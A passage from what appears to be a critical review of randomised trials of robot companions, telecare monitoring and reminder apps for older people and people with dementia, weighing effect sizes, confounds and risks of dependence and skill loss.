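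Residents with the robot seal also showed more anger than those in usual care in weeks one and five. When the researchers rewatched the videos, they found that a few people accounted for most of the anger and that it was not directed at the robot. Some were angry because the session had interrupted what they were doing, some because other residents kept handling the seal, and some because the assistant took it away.

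### Do robots beat plush toys?

The toy comparison bears on what ethicists call the "double-benefit" argument, that social robots improve older people's well-being and autonomy and also use scarce money and staff time more efficiently. *Increasing efficiency and well-being* (Haltaufderheide, Lucht and colleagues, 2023) tested this argument against 39 reports of comparative studies, most of them on PARO. It found reasonable support for benefits to mood, at least for some people, and very little for gains in efficiency.

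Older comparisons of robots with toys agree with Moyle's. In a study of nine care-home residents with severe cognitive decline, a robot cat called NeCoRo and a plush toy did not differ significantly in how much they calmed or engaged the residents. In another, 13 people with severe dementia were as engaged by a toy dog as by AIBO, a robot dog. Studies this small can detect only very large differences, so they add little to Moyle's trial. Together, the studies fairly consistently suggest that a robot holds people's attention better than a toy but doesn't make them feel much better.

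Haltaufderheide and colleagues overstate the difference in cost-effectiveness, though, when they cite an economic analysis of the Australian trial to describe PARO as far less cost-effective than the plush version. According to that analysis, *The cost effectiveness of using PARO, a therapeutic robotic seal* (2018), PARO cost $50.47 more per resident than usual care, and the plush version cost $37.26 more. Each point of agitation avoided on the staff-rated scale cost $13.01 with PARO and $12.85 with the plush version.

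These ratios imply that PARO prevented about 3.9 points of agitation per resident and the toy about 2.9, so the extra point from the robot cost about $13.50. That would seem a fair price if the difference were real, but the trial found no significant difference in agitation between the groups. The extra $13 may therefore have bought only longer looks and a bit more conversation. The analysis still suggests that both seals are cheap compared with group activities or sensory therapies, so a home with little money could reasonably start with a toy.

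Haltaufderheide and colleagues found no evidence in the studies they reviewed that robots had freed care workers for other tasks. Several of the better results for social behaviour came from group sessions, which need someone to run them. Moyle and colleagues advise using PARO when staff are busy elsewhere, but not as a substitute for them.

The review also reports possible harms. In an early trial with 18 people, those with severe dementia wandered more when they had PARO. In a Spanish trial that Kim and Jeon also include, people with dementia at a day centre had a slightly lower quality of life with PARO than without it. Neither result is strong, but both fit a prediction interval that extends below zero.

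The review's evidence on autonomy is indirect. Haltaufderheide and colleagues define autonomy as self-determination and regard well-being as a precondition for it, so they count better mood as support for both. But a resident can enjoy a robot seal every afternoon without having any say in the rest of her day.

### PARO with little help from staff

Robots would save more staff time if residents could use them on their own. Inoue, Kono and colleagues (2026), in *A Randomized Trial Using PARO with Minimal Caregiver Involvement*, tried this in six Japanese group homes for people with dementia. Staff put a PARO on the common-room table for an hour, with one robot for every four or five participants, and invited people to play with it. They stepped in only to help someone reach it or to stop one person monopolising it. The homes were randomly assigned to hold these sessions once or three times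 a week for a month.

Staff found residents' symptoms less of a burden in the homes with three sessions a week than in those with one. The change in burden score favoured the homes with three sessions by 3.3 points (confidence interval 0.3 to 6.3). Symptom severity also improved by 2.0 points more in these homes, but the interval ran from a 4.1-point improvement to a slight worsening, so the difference could be due to chance.

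The trial has serious weaknesses. COVID-19 ended it early, and the analysis included 85 people instead of the planned 147. Residents in the three-session homes started with much milder symptoms (an average severity of 5.4, compared with 8.5). The outside assessors didn't know how often each home used the robot, but the scores came from each home's chief care worker, who presumably did. One of the researchers, Takanori Shibata, works at the institute that developed PARO.

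Since every home had the robot, the trial can't show whether PARO is better than no PARO. Inoue and colleagues left out a control group because they considered the benefit well established, a judgement that the later meta-analysis suggests was premature. The trial also can't show whether the robot saved staff work, because the burden score records how troublesome staff found the symptoms, and nobody measured the hours staff spent on care.

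Residents had more freedom in this study than in most PARO trials, because they could pick up the seal or ignore it. But staff still decided when to bring it out and put it away. The study did not include people who obviously disliked the seal, so the results apply to those who were willing to have it around.

### BOCCO emo in Tokyo

Most robot trials take place in institutions, where other people are nearby. For *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Digital Social Robots in Reducing Loneliness*, Murayama and Takase (2025) recruited 73 lonely people aged 65 and over who lived alone in or near Tokyo. Their average age was 82, and nearly all were women. Half had a small talking robot called BOCCO emo at home for four weeks, and the others had no new service until the study ended.

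BOCCO emo gave reminders about medicines, meals and appointments, and offered quizzes and greetings at set times. When a participant spoke to it, the robot sent the recording to trained human operators, who worked in shifts around the clock, and read out the reply they wrote. Relatives could send messages in the same way. Participants exchanged an average of 5.5 messages a day with the robot. They seem to have known about the operators, since some said that human replies made the conversations feel authentic.

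Loneliness fell by 3.7 points in the robot group and 0.6 in the control group, on a scale from 20 to 80. The difference of 3.1 points (confidence interval 0.4 to 5.9) is a standardised effect of about 0.3, and less than half of the 7 points that Murayama and Takase considered meaningful when they planned the trial. Psychological well-being also improved slightly. There was no clear change in depression or in people's confidence in managing their own health, which was the trial's closest measure of autonomy.

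The trial was unusual in counting contact with other people, which critics fear robots will replace and supporters hope they will increase. Average contact barely changed in either group. Participants with the robot reported 36.6 contacts a month with friends, neighbours and relatives before the trial and 36.8 at the end, while the control group went from 37.3 to 37.4. The difference between these changes was 0.1 contacts, with a confidence interval from −7.6 to 7.8. This rules out a collapse in social contact over the four weeks, but not a loss or gain of about a fifth.

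Participants' comments were more positive than the counts. One woman had introduced the robot to her friends, who talked about it, and another enjoyed talking to her daughter and grandchildren through it. Murayama and Takase took such remarks to mean that the robot had led to more frequent social contact. The counts don't support this, although they might not include messages relatives sent through the robot, because the questionnaire covered meetings, phone calls, emails and faxes.

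The operators make the main result hard to interpret. Someone who gets several thoughtful replies a day from another person has gained company, even if a machine reads them out. The control group had nothing comparable, such as phone calls with the same operators, so the trial can't separate the effect of the robot from that of the people. Murayama and Takase expect the results to carry over to fully automatic robots, but their trial provides no direct evidence for that, and a language-model companion would need its own trial.

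The security company SECOM, which helped provide the service, also paid for the study. Its staff delivered the robots and handed out the questionnaires. They gave out the second questionnaire when they collected the robot, so some participants may have answered more positively to please a friendly visitor, or more negatively because they were losing the robot.

### Pepper in care homes

Pepper is a humanoid robot that can hold a conversation. Researchers on the CARESSES project gave it software designed to adapt to the culture of the person it was talking to. *The CARESSES study protocol* describes a planned trial with 45 care-home residents in England and Japan who were physically and cognitively well enough to take part, with equal numbers identifying as English, Indian and Japanese. One group would have Pepper with the full software, another would have Pepper with a limited version, and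 the third would receive their usual care. Each robot user was to spend up to 18 hours with Pepper over two weeks.

Thirty-three residents completed the study. *The CARESSES Randomised Controlled Trial* reports that emotional well-being improved more with the full version than with usual care, as it did for both robot groups combined. A slight fall in loneliness among robot users was not statistically significant, and ratings of physical health did not change.

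Kim and Jeon estimate the effect on emotional well-being at 1.14, which would be very large, but the confidence interval runs from 0.23 to 2.04. Judging from the published statistics, the comparison between the full version and usual care involved only about 21 people. The usual-care group also had no substitute for the robot's company. Schulz's experiment with visitors suggests that eighteen hours with a friendly student might have helped as much, and a tablet computer might have too.

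### Dependence, contact and life after the robot

None of these trials tested whether people became dependent on the robot, either emotionally, by asking whether they would be distressed without it, or functionally, by comparing what they could do unaided before and after. Only Murayama and Takase counted contact with friends and family. The Australian researchers coded whether residents used the robotic seal to engage with other people during the sessions, and found that it did no better than the toy.

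The closest thing to a measure of physical function comes from a further analysis of the Australian trial, in which some residents wore armbands that counted their steps. *Effectiveness of Companion Robot Care for Dementia*, an earlier meta-analysis, lists greater reductions with PARO in daytime and night-time steps and in daytime physical activity. Residents may have paced less because they felt calmer, which would be a good result. They may also have sat with the seal when they would otherwise have walked, which would matter a great deal to someone at risk of losing the ability to walk. Step counts aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations, and they don't measure how well residents could walk.

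A few other studies in Haltaufderheide and colleagues' review did look at daily activities. One compared two service robots in a New Zealand retirement village and found no difference between them in residents' mobility, everyday self-care, mood or quality of life.

At least two trials followed people after the sessions had stopped. In a Norwegian trial, residents with dementia met around PARO in groups for 12 weeks. At a later follow-up they were less agitated and less depressed than the controls, though both confidence intervals only just exclude zero. Moyle and colleagues assessed their residents again five weeks after the last session and found that the benefits had mostly gone. The effect in Norway may have lasted because residents met in a group with a leader, whereas the Australian residents were alone with PARO, but the trials differed in too many other ways to be sure.

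The Australian follow-up is somewhat reassuring about withdrawal, as it found no sign of the steep decline that Schulz saw after the student visits ended. Five weeks on, the trial detected no more sadness, anger or anxiety in residents who had had the robot than in those in usual care. A few people showed anger when an assistant took the seal away, but it was apparently short-lived.

But these residents had spent at most seven and a half hours with the robot, and most had severe dementia, so many may not have remembered it. They are a poor guide to how losing a talking robot would affect someone with a good memory who had lived with it for a year. Researchers could test this by leaving robots with people for many months, randomly choosing who gives theirs up first, and comparing the two groups' distress and contact with friends. Taking a companion away for an experiment is hard to justify,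 but pilot projects already take robots back when their funding ends, and staggering the collection dates at random would add little to the harm.

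## Randomised trials of telecare and home monitoring

Telecare automatically monitors older people living at home and alerts someone else when they may be in trouble. The people monitored need to do little or nothing. Bower, Cartwright and colleagues (2011), in *A comprehensive evaluation of the impact of telemonitoring*, distinguish it from telehealth, in which patients exchange data with health staff. Two large English trials have tested whether telecare keeps people out of care homes.

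### From sensor to response

Suppose a man with dementia opens his front door at three in the morning. In a typical system, this is what happens next:

1. A sensor on the door signals to a base unit in his home.
2. The base unit sends an alert down the telephone line to a monitoring centre, which has staff on duty day and night.
3. Someone at the centre tries to speak to him through the base unit or by phone.
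4. If he needs help or doesn't answer, the centre rings his daughter or the emergency services.
5. His daughter gets dressed and goes to look for him.

The sensor can't stop a person leaving or bring them back, so the system depends on how well someone responds to the alarm. A slow response or a run of false alarms can make it useless, even if every device works.

Pendant alarms are older and simpler than automatic sensors. Steventon, Bardsley and colleagues (2013), in *Effect of telecare on use of health and social care services*, put the number of users in the UK at 1.5 million. A pendant does nothing until its wearer presses the button, so it can't help someone who is unconscious or has forgotten what the button is for. But the wearer decides when to call for help, whereas someone with a door sensor has no say at the time in who learns that they have gone out.

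*Does telecare prolong community living in dementia?*, the protocol for one of the two trials, lists the claims made for the technology: less need for care at home, fewer unnecessary hospital admissions, and later entry to residential care or none at all. Telecare could plausibly delay a move because a quick response might keep a fall from causing serious harm, and because a family that worries less might carry on caring for longer. Steventon and colleagues also raise the opposite possibility, that monitoring reveals unnoticed needs and so increases the use of services.

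The same trial was designed to extend the time that people could "live independently and safely" at home. That aim combines time at home, independence and safety, which don't always occur together. A family can make a man safer by locking his front door, and he may stay at home for years with less control over his day than he would have had in a good care home. A woman who insists on walking to the shops alone has more control and probably more risk. Evidence that people are safer or stay at home longer therefore doesn't show that they have more control.

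### The ATTILA trial

*Assistive technology and telecare to maintain independent living at home* (Gathercole, Bradley and colleagues, 2021) reports the results of ATTILA, a trial of 495 people in England with dementia or suspected dementia. Their average age was 81, and about half had a carer living with them. A health or social care professional had judged that each might benefit from telecare.

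The researchers randomly assigned 248 people to a full telecare package, which local services chose and installed. It could include fall detectors, door sensors, location trackers, medicine dispensers and monitored smoke alarms. The other 247 could have only a pendant alarm, a key safe, and smoke and carbon monoxide detectors that weren't linked to a monitoring centre. Both groups could also use paid carers, meal deliveries and day centres. The trial therefore tested what the extra equipment adds to the basic set, and can't show whether a pendant alarm is better than nothing.

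In the full-package group, families were wholly or partly responsible for answering alerts from about 60% of the monitored devices.

Researchers assessed participants for 104 weeks and then telephoned their carers every six months to ask where they were living. By week 104, 75 people in each group had moved permanently into a care home. (The published report gives two-year "admission" rates of 65.6% and 63.4%, but these are evidently the proportions who had not been admitted.)

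The main analysis used a hazard ratio to compare the rates at which the two groups entered care homes over the whole follow-up. A ratio of 1 means no difference, and a ratio below 1 means a lower rate with the full package. The unadjusted ratio was 0.76 (95% confidence interval 0.58 to 1.01), which is close to statistical significance. But people with the full package were slightly less disabled at the start, and disability strongly predicted admission. Adjusting for this raised the ratio to 0.84 (0.63 to 1.12), so the data are compatible with an admission rate anywhere from 37% lower to 12% higher with the full package.

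The researchers designed the trial to detect a fall in two-year admissions from 50% to 35%, equivalent to a hazard ratio of about 0.62. The adjusted interval only just excludes an effect that large. A smaller delay in admission, which families might still value, remains possible.

Nearly all of the gap between the groups appeared after the second year, when 18 people with the full package and 32 with the basic one moved into care. The difference seems more likely to reflect chance or the groups' different starting points than telecare taking two years to start working, especially since fewer than half of the original participants were still in the trial and living at home by then.

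### Safety incidents

ATTILA counted an incident as serious if, for example, it put someone in hospital, required the emergency services or led to a permanent move into care. The researchers also classified the reasons people entered care homes. The table shows the number of people in each category, and one person could have several kinds of incident.

| | Serious incident, full package | Serious incident, basic package | Reason for entering care, full package | Reason for entering care, basic package |
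|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls | 86 | 88 | 13 | 13 |
| Wandering | 25 | 36 | 5 | 13 |
| Safety concerns | 13 | 5 | 12 | 4 |
| Behaviour | 5 | 16 | 8 | 10 |
| Loss of daily living abilities | not a category | not a category | 14 | 29 |
| Any | 195 | 201 | 93 | 107 |

The full package didn't make people measurably safer. About four in five people in each group had at least one serious incident. Falls were almost equally common across groups, which is unsurprising because fall detectors can't prevent falls. They can shorten the time someone spends on the floor, but these counts don't measure that.

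Fewer people with the full package moved into care because of wandering, but more moved because of safety concerns. These differences may partly reflect how the researchers classified admissions. They assigned each admission to a single category and checked for safety concerns first, so a case that involved both would have counted only under safety. The two categories combined account for 17 admissions in each group.

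The difference in admissions for loss of daily living abilities (14 against 29) is the result most relevant to whether people kept their skills, but it is weak evidence that reminders and prompts helped them keep managing for themselves. The basic group was more disabled to begin with. The researchers also compared ten reasons for admission and eleven types of incident, so about one of the 21 differences would look significant by chance alone. Reasons for admission also don't measure what someone can do, with or without a device.

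### Quality of life and carers

ATTILA's least expected result was that people with the full package had fewer quality-adjusted life years over two years than people with the basic package (1.201 versus 1.306). The researchers calculated these from participants' own answers to the EQ-5D, a questionnaire about mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain, and anxiety or depression. The difference of −0.105 (confidence interval −0.204 to −0.007) is equivalent to losing about 38 days of full health.

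Carers answered the same questionnaire on the participants' behalf, and their answers showed no such difference. By the carers' ratings, people with the full package had 0.030 more quality-adjusted life years (interval −0.058 to 0.117). Carers rated everyone's health much lower than the participants did.

The participants' result warrants caution. Among those still taking part at two years, a quarter of the full-package group and a third of the basic group gave no usable rating. If the people missing from the basic group were doing worst, that group's average would look too good. The calculation also didn't adjust for differences at the start. A separate analysis of changes in the scores did adjust for them, and it found no significant difference between the groups.

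The result still deserves attention, because only people with dementia can report directly what it is like to live with the equipment, and their carers may judge it partly by how much it reassures them. Researchers who spent time in some of the homes saw the technology avert crises but also disrupt everyday life, so a loss of well-being is plausible. That possibility needs testing in another trial, and it is a reason not to assume that extra monitoring is harmless.

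Carers' own scores showed no sign of reassurance either. After 24 weeks, the average score on a burden scale from 0 to 88 was 29.7 for carers of people with the full package and 30.0 for carers of people with the basic one. Depression and anxiety didn't differ significantly, and the results were similar for husbands, wives and partners. The researchers stopped this analysis at 24 weeks because many carers had dropped out by the later assessments, so it could have missed a benefit that took longer to appear.

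The full package cost about £119 more per person, and total spending on health and social care did not clearly differ. A council couldn't justify the package by savings, but it wouldn't lose much money on it.

### Equipment that did not match the need

One defence of telecare is that many ATTILA participants never got the right equipment. The researchers checked the assessments against 14 areas from the local services' own forms, such as memory, mobility and social support, and found that the average assessment dealt with about seven. The number of needs an assessor identified was only weakly related to the number of devices recommended.

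By week 24, services had not installed 53% of the devices that assessors had recommended for the full-package group. Of the 704 devices they had installed, 62% had not been recommended.

That second figure overstates the mismatch, because 258 of the 438 unrecommended devices were basic items such as key safes and ordinary smoke detectors, which do little harm when installed without a recommendation. Among the more specialised devices, 44% of those installed had not been recommended. But services also failed to install 54% of the specialised devices that assessors had recommended.

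In *Differences in assistive technology installed for people with dementia living at home*, Curnow, Rush and colleagues (2021) found that the equipment ATTILA participants received depended more on their living arrangements and support from a carer than on their level of risk or cognitive impairment. Services most often gave location trackers and movement alerts to people who lived with someone, and pendant alarms to people whose carer lived elsewhere. This is partly sensible, since somebody nearby has to respond to a movement alert at night. Curnow and colleagues suggest that the pattern also reflects the carer's own needs and role in the assessment, which raises the question of whether the device is for the carer or the person with dementia.

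The mismatch leaves open the possibility that well-chosen telecare works, but it isn't evidence that it does. Looking only at the ATTILA participants who got what their assessor recommended wouldn't settle the question, because they may also have had more persistent relatives or a better-run council, and either could keep someone at home for longer. A fair test would randomly assign people to careful matching or to the usual service and install the equipment promptly in both groups.

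ATTILA measured the right thing for a council deciding whether to expand its existing service, because hurried assessors, missing equipment and relatives who unplug devices are all part of telecare as people receive it. The trial is much less informative for an engineer who wants to know whether a particular sensor can help a particular person.

### The Whole System Demonstrator

An earlier, larger trial, the Whole System Demonstrator, had produced a similar result in a broader group of people. It recruited 2,600 people with social care needs through 217 general practices in Cornwall, Kent and Newham, and randomly assigned each practice to telecare or usual care. Participants' average age was 75. The telecare group received a base unit, a pendant and about four other devices. Some people in the usual care group already had a pendant alarm or smoke detector.

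Steventon and colleagues used health and social care records to follow 2,426 participants for 12 months. In the telecare group, 46.8% went into hospital at least once, compared with 49.2% of controls. The difference became statistically significant with one method of adjusting for the groups' characteristics but not with another, so it is weak evidence of a benefit. Death rates were similar in both groups (8.7% and 8.9%).

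Only 3.1% of the telecare group and 3.2% of the controls entered a care home. With so few admissions, the confidence interval around the odds ratio of 0.95 runs from 0.57 to 1.59, which is compatible with a large reduction or a large increase. Most of these people weren't close to needing a care home. ATTILA is the better test of whether telecare affects care home admissions, because its participants were at much higher risk and the researchers followed them for longer.

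In *The effect of telecare on the quality of life and psychological well-being*, Hirani, Beynon and colleagues (2014) analysed well-being questionnaires from 873 participants without cognitive impairment. Those with telecare scored higher on a measure of mental quality of life than those without it (43.7 against 40.5). The researchers describe the effect as small. Physical quality of life did not change, and the participants knew whether they had telecare, which may have influenced their answers.

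This modest gain seems to conflict with the lower self-ratings in ATTILA. Perhaps telecare reassures people who understand that help is on hand but unsettles those who have forgotten what the system is and hear an unfamiliar voice coming from a box. This explanation fits both results, but nobody has tested it directly, and the trials also differed in their questionnaires and in the equipment their control groups had.

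Li, Allore and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering treatment effect heterogeneity in pragmatic gerontology trials*, reanalysed the same questionnaire study to see whether telecare could have helped some people and harmed others without this showing in the average. Some participants had died or become too ill to answer, which could distort the comparison between groups. If telecare kept some very frail people alive, their low scores would pull down the telecare group's average and make the technology look less effective than it was. Li and colleagues therefore estimated the effect among people who would have been well enough to answer in either group.

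The estimated effect of telecare on these people's self-rated health was −0.6 points on a scale from 0 to 100, with an interval from −3.6 to 2.5. Estimates for smaller groups varied more. People in the most deprived areas who lived with someone else gained about 7 points, and people in the least deprived areas lost about 4. Both intervals include zero, and the researchers searched for these groups after the trial, so the pattern is only a hypothesis for future trials to test. It is plausible, because an alert is more useful when someone at home can respond.

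### Control over one's day

The questionnaire study included one measure with some bearing on control, the ICECAP-O, which covers older people's love and friendship, security, enjoyment, sense of being valued, and ability to be independent. Hirani and colleagues reported no significant effect of telecare on the total score. But someone who felt more secure and less independent might end up with the same total as before.

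Hirani and colleagues also mention "accelerated functional deskilling" as a worry that users may have about being monitored, but none of their measures tested unaided performance. Most alarms aren't very likely to cause loss of skill through disuse, because a smoke detector or door sensor doesn't do a task that the person used to do. Medicine dispensers and reminders can take over such tasks, but a trial that combines them with alarms can't show how either affects people's abilities.

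A more plausible risk with alarms is that other people visit less. Steventon and colleagues found that both groups received paid home care for about 15 weeks of the year, which is mildly reassuring. But they counted weeks of paid care, not hours, so they would have missed shorter visits or fewer visits from family.

The choice of equipment in ATTILA also suggests that services prioritised safety over leisure. Of the 888 devices they installed for the full-package group over two years, 338 were for safety, 160 gave reminders or prompts, and only four supported leisure. Someone whose main complaint was that he could no longer work the radio was unlikely to get a device to help with that.

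Of the devices, location trackers have the most obvious potential to increase freedom. A family that can find a man if he gets lost may stop locking the door, but the tracker may also make it easier to fetch him back whenever he goes further than they like. ATTILA can't show which happens more often, partly because services had installed only 28 trackers and 37 movement alerts in the full-package group by week 24. Among people at high risk of wandering, 12 of 18 with the full package and 14 of 19 with the basic one entered a care home, but these numbers are far too small to show an effect.

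The trial's count of wandering incidents also leaves the question open. The full-package group had 36 serious incidents and the basic group had 71, but a few people may have had many of them, and the number of people affected did not differ significantly. Even a clear reduction could mean either that people went out as often as before and got lost less, or that they went out less. To tell these apart, researchers would need to record how often people leave home alone, how long they stay out, and how often someone stops them or brings them back against their wishes.

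## Randomised trials of reminders, prompts and mobility aids

Reminders and walking frames do some of a person's remembering or balancing, so devices like these are more likely than alarms or robot pets to make people lose a skill. The main trials of reminders didn't test how well people remember tasks without them, but a trial of a walking robot did test how people walk without it.

### Two rival predictions

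One prediction is that people lose abilities they don't use. Someone who leans on a walking frame puts less load on their legs and seldom has to catch their own balance, so their leg strength and balance may get worse. Someone whose tablet computer tells them when to take their pills may lose the habit of checking the time.

The rival prediction is that a device frees effort and keeps people active. A woman with a walking frame may go to the shops every day because she feels safe, which gives her legs more exercise than staying at home did. A man with a pill reminder may have more attention for things he finds harder, and may stay healthier because he takes his pills.

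The first prediction implies a negative skill-loss effect and the second a positive one. Which is right probably depends on what the person would do without the device. A walking frame reduces effort for someone who would otherwise have walked unaided, but it adds exercise for someone who would have stayed in a chair. Both can be true of the same person if her stamina improves while her balance gets worse.

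Two small studies of motorised hip robots make both predictions plausible. In *Gait performance and foot pressure distribution during wearable robot-assisted gait*, 30 older adults walked faster and took longer steps with the robot's help, but their thigh and calf muscles did less work at some points in the stride, which is how disuse would begin. In *Modular hip exoskeleton improves walking function and reduces sedentary time*, 12 people over 65 trained with a similar robot for twelve half-hour sessions and afterwards spent less of their time sitting.

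The memory ability at stake is mostly prospective memory, which means remembering to do something later, such as taking a pill at noon. *Reminders Eliminate Age-Related Declines in Prospective Memory* (Ball, Peper and Robison, 2024) describes setting an alarm as a way of offloading this task to the environment. As the title indicates, older people can do very well with reminders. This does not establish how well they would do if the alarm failed after they had relied on it for a year.

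### SMART4MD

The largest of the reminder trials tested SMART4MD, a tablet app for people with mild cognitive impairment. *Effects of the Digital App "Support, Monitoring and Reminder Technology for Mild Dementia"* (Ghani, Thant and colleagues, 2026) reports on 1,078 people in Spain and Sweden, with an average age of about 75, who each took part with a relative or other informal carer. The researchers randomly assigned them either to receive a tablet with the app and a 90-minute training session or to continue with standard care.

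The app gave reminders about medicines and appointments, and offered games and photographs. According to *Feasibility-Usability Study of a Tablet App*, users and carers could switch features on and off, and users could choose who received information about their health. This control could be called autonomy, but the trial's outcome measures did not include how much control people felt they had.

After 18 months, quality of life was 0.75 points higher in the app group (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 1.42) on a scale from 13 to 52. The standardised effect was about 0.15, smaller than the 0.2 the trial was designed to detect.

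The result also depends on the method of analysis. The trial's protocol had specified a simpler comparison of how much each group's scores changed, which gave a non-significant difference of 0.32 points (interval −0.50 to 1.14). The 0.75 is for a combined score in which the participant's own rating counts twice as much as the carer's. Neither rating alone differed significantly between the groups at 18 months. The gain may be real, but it is far from certain, especially since everyone knew who had the app.

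Ghani and colleagues also report that the app group had accumulated 0.035 more quality-adjusted life years after six months, a highly significant difference. The difference is probably an artefact. The two groups' health scores were almost identical at the start and at six months, so over the same period they should have accumulated almost the same total. But the researchers used the actual number of days between each person's visits, and the published averages imply that the app group's six-month visit came about two weeks later than the control group's, which seems to account for most of the difference.

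Medication adherence was the outcome closest to the app's purpose. Nurses counted leftover pills for two of each person's regular medicines. At 18 months, 47.4% of the app group and 38.5% of the control group had taken both roughly as prescribed, a difference of 9 percentage points (interval −2 to 20). The comparison included only 296 people, too few to distinguish a substantial benefit from none. The app group also still had their tablet computers, so the result shows how well they took their medicines with the app available.

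Of 312 people in the app group, 299 opened the app at least once in the first six months but only 195 did in the next six. In interviews with 16 participants, people said they didn't find the reminders useful. Ghani and colleagues found a statistically significant gain in quality of life among people who opened the app more than 125 times in a year, but not among those who opened it less. However, the two gains (0.92 and 0.68 points) are so close that they provide little evidence on whether using the app more helps.

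### What the null results can rule out

Participants also took the Mini-Mental State Examination, a 30-point test of memory, attention, orientation and language. They took it without the app, so it measures unaided performance. At 18 months, the app group scored 0.17 points higher than the control group (interval −0.27 to 0.61). Given the interval, the app is unlikely to have lowered the average score by more than about a quarter of a point. This is useful evidence against the fear that relying on a reminder app for a year or so weakens general cognitive ability.

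The test result is much weaker evidence about the skill that the app replaces. The test includes questions about things like the date but no task that resembles noticing at noon that it is time for a pill, so a person could lose that habit completely without their score dropping.

The average also includes people who hardly used the app. If only half of the group used it enough to be affected, an average loss of 0.27 points would mean an average loss of 0.54 among those users. About 40% of participants in each group had dropped out by the end. They tended to have lower scores at the start, so the trial provides the least evidence about people whose abilities were already weakest. Ghani and colleagues also cite a suggestion that meaningful changes on this test take at least three years to appear. Cohort studies can follow people for that long, though without random assignment.

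The trial's results on daily activities have a different limitation. Participants' scores on eight instrumental activities of daily living fell in both groups:

| Average score out of 8 | App group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 6.71 | 6.65 |
| After 6 months | 6.17 | 6.19 |
| After 12 months | 6.00 | 6.11 |
| After 18 months | 5.83 | 5.88 |

The difference at 18 months was −0.05 (interval −0.30 to 0.21), so the app probably changed the average score by less than a third of one activity in either direction. But the scale measures how people manage in ordinary life, where the app group had the app, so it combines the app's support with any loss of skill. The likeliest explanation for a total near zero seems to be that the app did nothing, given how little people used it. The result would look the same, though, if the app helped a bit and eroded unaided ability by the same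 amount.

To separate these, researchers would have to take the reminders away for a while. Two studies outside eldercare show how. *Clinical Effect Size of an Educational Intervention in the Home*, the protocol for a study of people who have had a stroke, planned four weeks of phone reminders about a therapist's advice. The researchers would then remove the app and later check whether people still followed the advice, compared with people who had never had the app. Assignment to the app group depended partly on owning a suitable phone, so the groups could have differed in other ways.

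*Smartphone-based study reminders can be a double-edged sword* describes an experiment with young students learning vocabulary. One group received reminders on about 16 of 36 days, and a control group received none. If the reminded students study less on their reminder-free days than the control group does, the reminders have made them less likely to study unprompted. The same design could test pill reminders, at least for medicines that are safe to miss occasionally.

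### Reminder app or voice recorder

Michael Scullin, a psychologist at Baylor University, led a trial comparing two memory aids in 52 people with mild cognitive impairment or mild dementia, whose average age was 75 (*Using smartphone technology to improve prospective memory functioning*, 2021). For four weeks, some used a phone app that reminded them at set times. The others used a voice recorder app, so they could dictate a plan but had to remember to play it back.

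The researchers gave everyone small jobs, such as phoning the laboratory on particular days or taking a photograph at a particular place. Participants completed about 52% of them. In the first week, people with the reminder app did better, as the researchers had expected, but by the fourth week people with the voice recorder were ahead.

In Baylor University's *Older Adults Can Improve Prospective Memory Functioning Using Smartphone Technology* (2021), Scullin takes the reversal to mean that people with cognitive impairment would probably need "booster" training to keep benefiting from a reminder app. On this explanation, they had begun to forget how to use the app or had stopped bothering to use it. The reversal also fits the disuse prediction. People with a voice recorder still have to do part of the remembering, and three weeks of doing so may have helped them, while users of the reminder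 app got no such practice.

The trial can't distinguish between these explanations, because nobody did the jobs without a phone and there was no group without a device. More than three-quarters of participants reported that they had become better at remembering things that mattered to them, but people might well report this after a month of training and regular assignments in a memory study, whatever app they had. Participants who used their app more did better, though perhaps because more capable people find apps easier to use. The researchers adjusted for initial cognitive ability and experience with smartphones, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

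TechANS Lab's *Smartphone-Based Solutions for Prospective Memory in Mild Cognitive Impairment and Dementia* describes a larger trial planned to follow this one. It will compare a reminder app with a paper-based memory system in 200 people, with booster training and follow-up after three and six months. This should show which aid people keep benefiting from. The trial would reveal more about skill loss if participants also tried some tasks without either aid.

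A much smaller study did compare people's performance with and without a phone reminder app (Hackett, Lehman and colleagues, 2020, *SmartPrompt Reminder Application Improves Everyday Task Completion and Reduces Inefficient Behaviors*). In a laboratory, ten people with mild cognitive impairment or mild dementia completed more tasks and did less checking with the app than without it. In the terms used for skill loss, this is a support effect, and it was measured on a single occasion.

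Without the app, people who checked more completed more tasks, so checking seems to have been a way of coping. With the app, this link was no longer significant. Supporters of the second prediction could reasonably say that the app spares people a tiring habit. But people still need that habit when the phone is flat, and if they lost it after months with the app, they would be worse off than before. A laboratory study of ten people can't show whether this happens.

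### VOICE-COG

Reminder apps often fail because people don't want the reminders. VOICE-COG, an Australian programme for people with early dementia or mild cognitive impairment, starts from what each person wants to do. It adapts the reablement that human carers provide and uses Amazon's voice assistant Alexa on a device with a screen.

*Feasibility of a Co-Designed Personalized Cognitive Reablement Program* (Yiannis, Macpherson and colleagues, 2026) reports a 12-week trial with 30 people, 15 of them in the programme group. Each person in that group met a psychologist by video call, together with a relative or other care partner, and chose two or three goals, such as getting to a weekly club, drinking enough water or writing their life story. The researchers then set up a device to give between 7 and 52 prompts a week, at times the participant had chosen. The control group had usual care and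 weekly emails with factsheets about dementia.

Nine of the 15 met or exceeded their goals overall, according to them and their care partners. The control group set no goals, so the trial cannot show how much the device contributed. Spending an hour with a psychologist setting a goal, such as going back to a club, may itself help someone achieve it.

People in the programme also reported using more memory strategies. Their score rose 5.0 points more than the control group's (interval 0.03 to 10.1). This was barely significant, and it was the only significant result among 16 questionnaire comparisons, so it could easily be due to chance. Even a real increase wouldn't show better memory, because using Alexa's lists, alarms and calendar is itself a memory strategy, and people may have been reporting that they used the device. The groups did not clearly differ in how well people said they remembered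 things, or in how much difficulty their care partners saw them having with daily activities.

Usability was poor, with an average score of 56.3 out of 100, which Yiannis and colleagues describe as marginally acceptable. They had to withdraw a cooking module after two weeks because the device's timing was off and people had trouble moving through recipes by voice. Still, 11 of the 15 participants said they would like to use the system frequently. Participants responded at least once a week to 70% of their goals on average, which is a respectable rate, though once a week is not a demanding standard.

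All the outcomes about memory and daily life came from questionnaires, so the trial didn't measure unaided performance. This gap is more serious here than in the other reminder studies, because reablement aims to leave people needing less help. A future trial could switch off the prompts after 12 weeks and record who still attends the club.

### COACH and graded prompting

Most reminders are the same for everyone and come at the same time whether or not the person needs them. Graded prompting adjusts the help to the person, and COACH, a system that guides people with dementia through washing their hands, is a well-documented example. Mihailidis, Boger and colleagues (2008), in *The COACH prompting system to assist older adults with dementia through handwashing*, describe how it works:

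1. A camera above the sink follows the person's hands and the towel.
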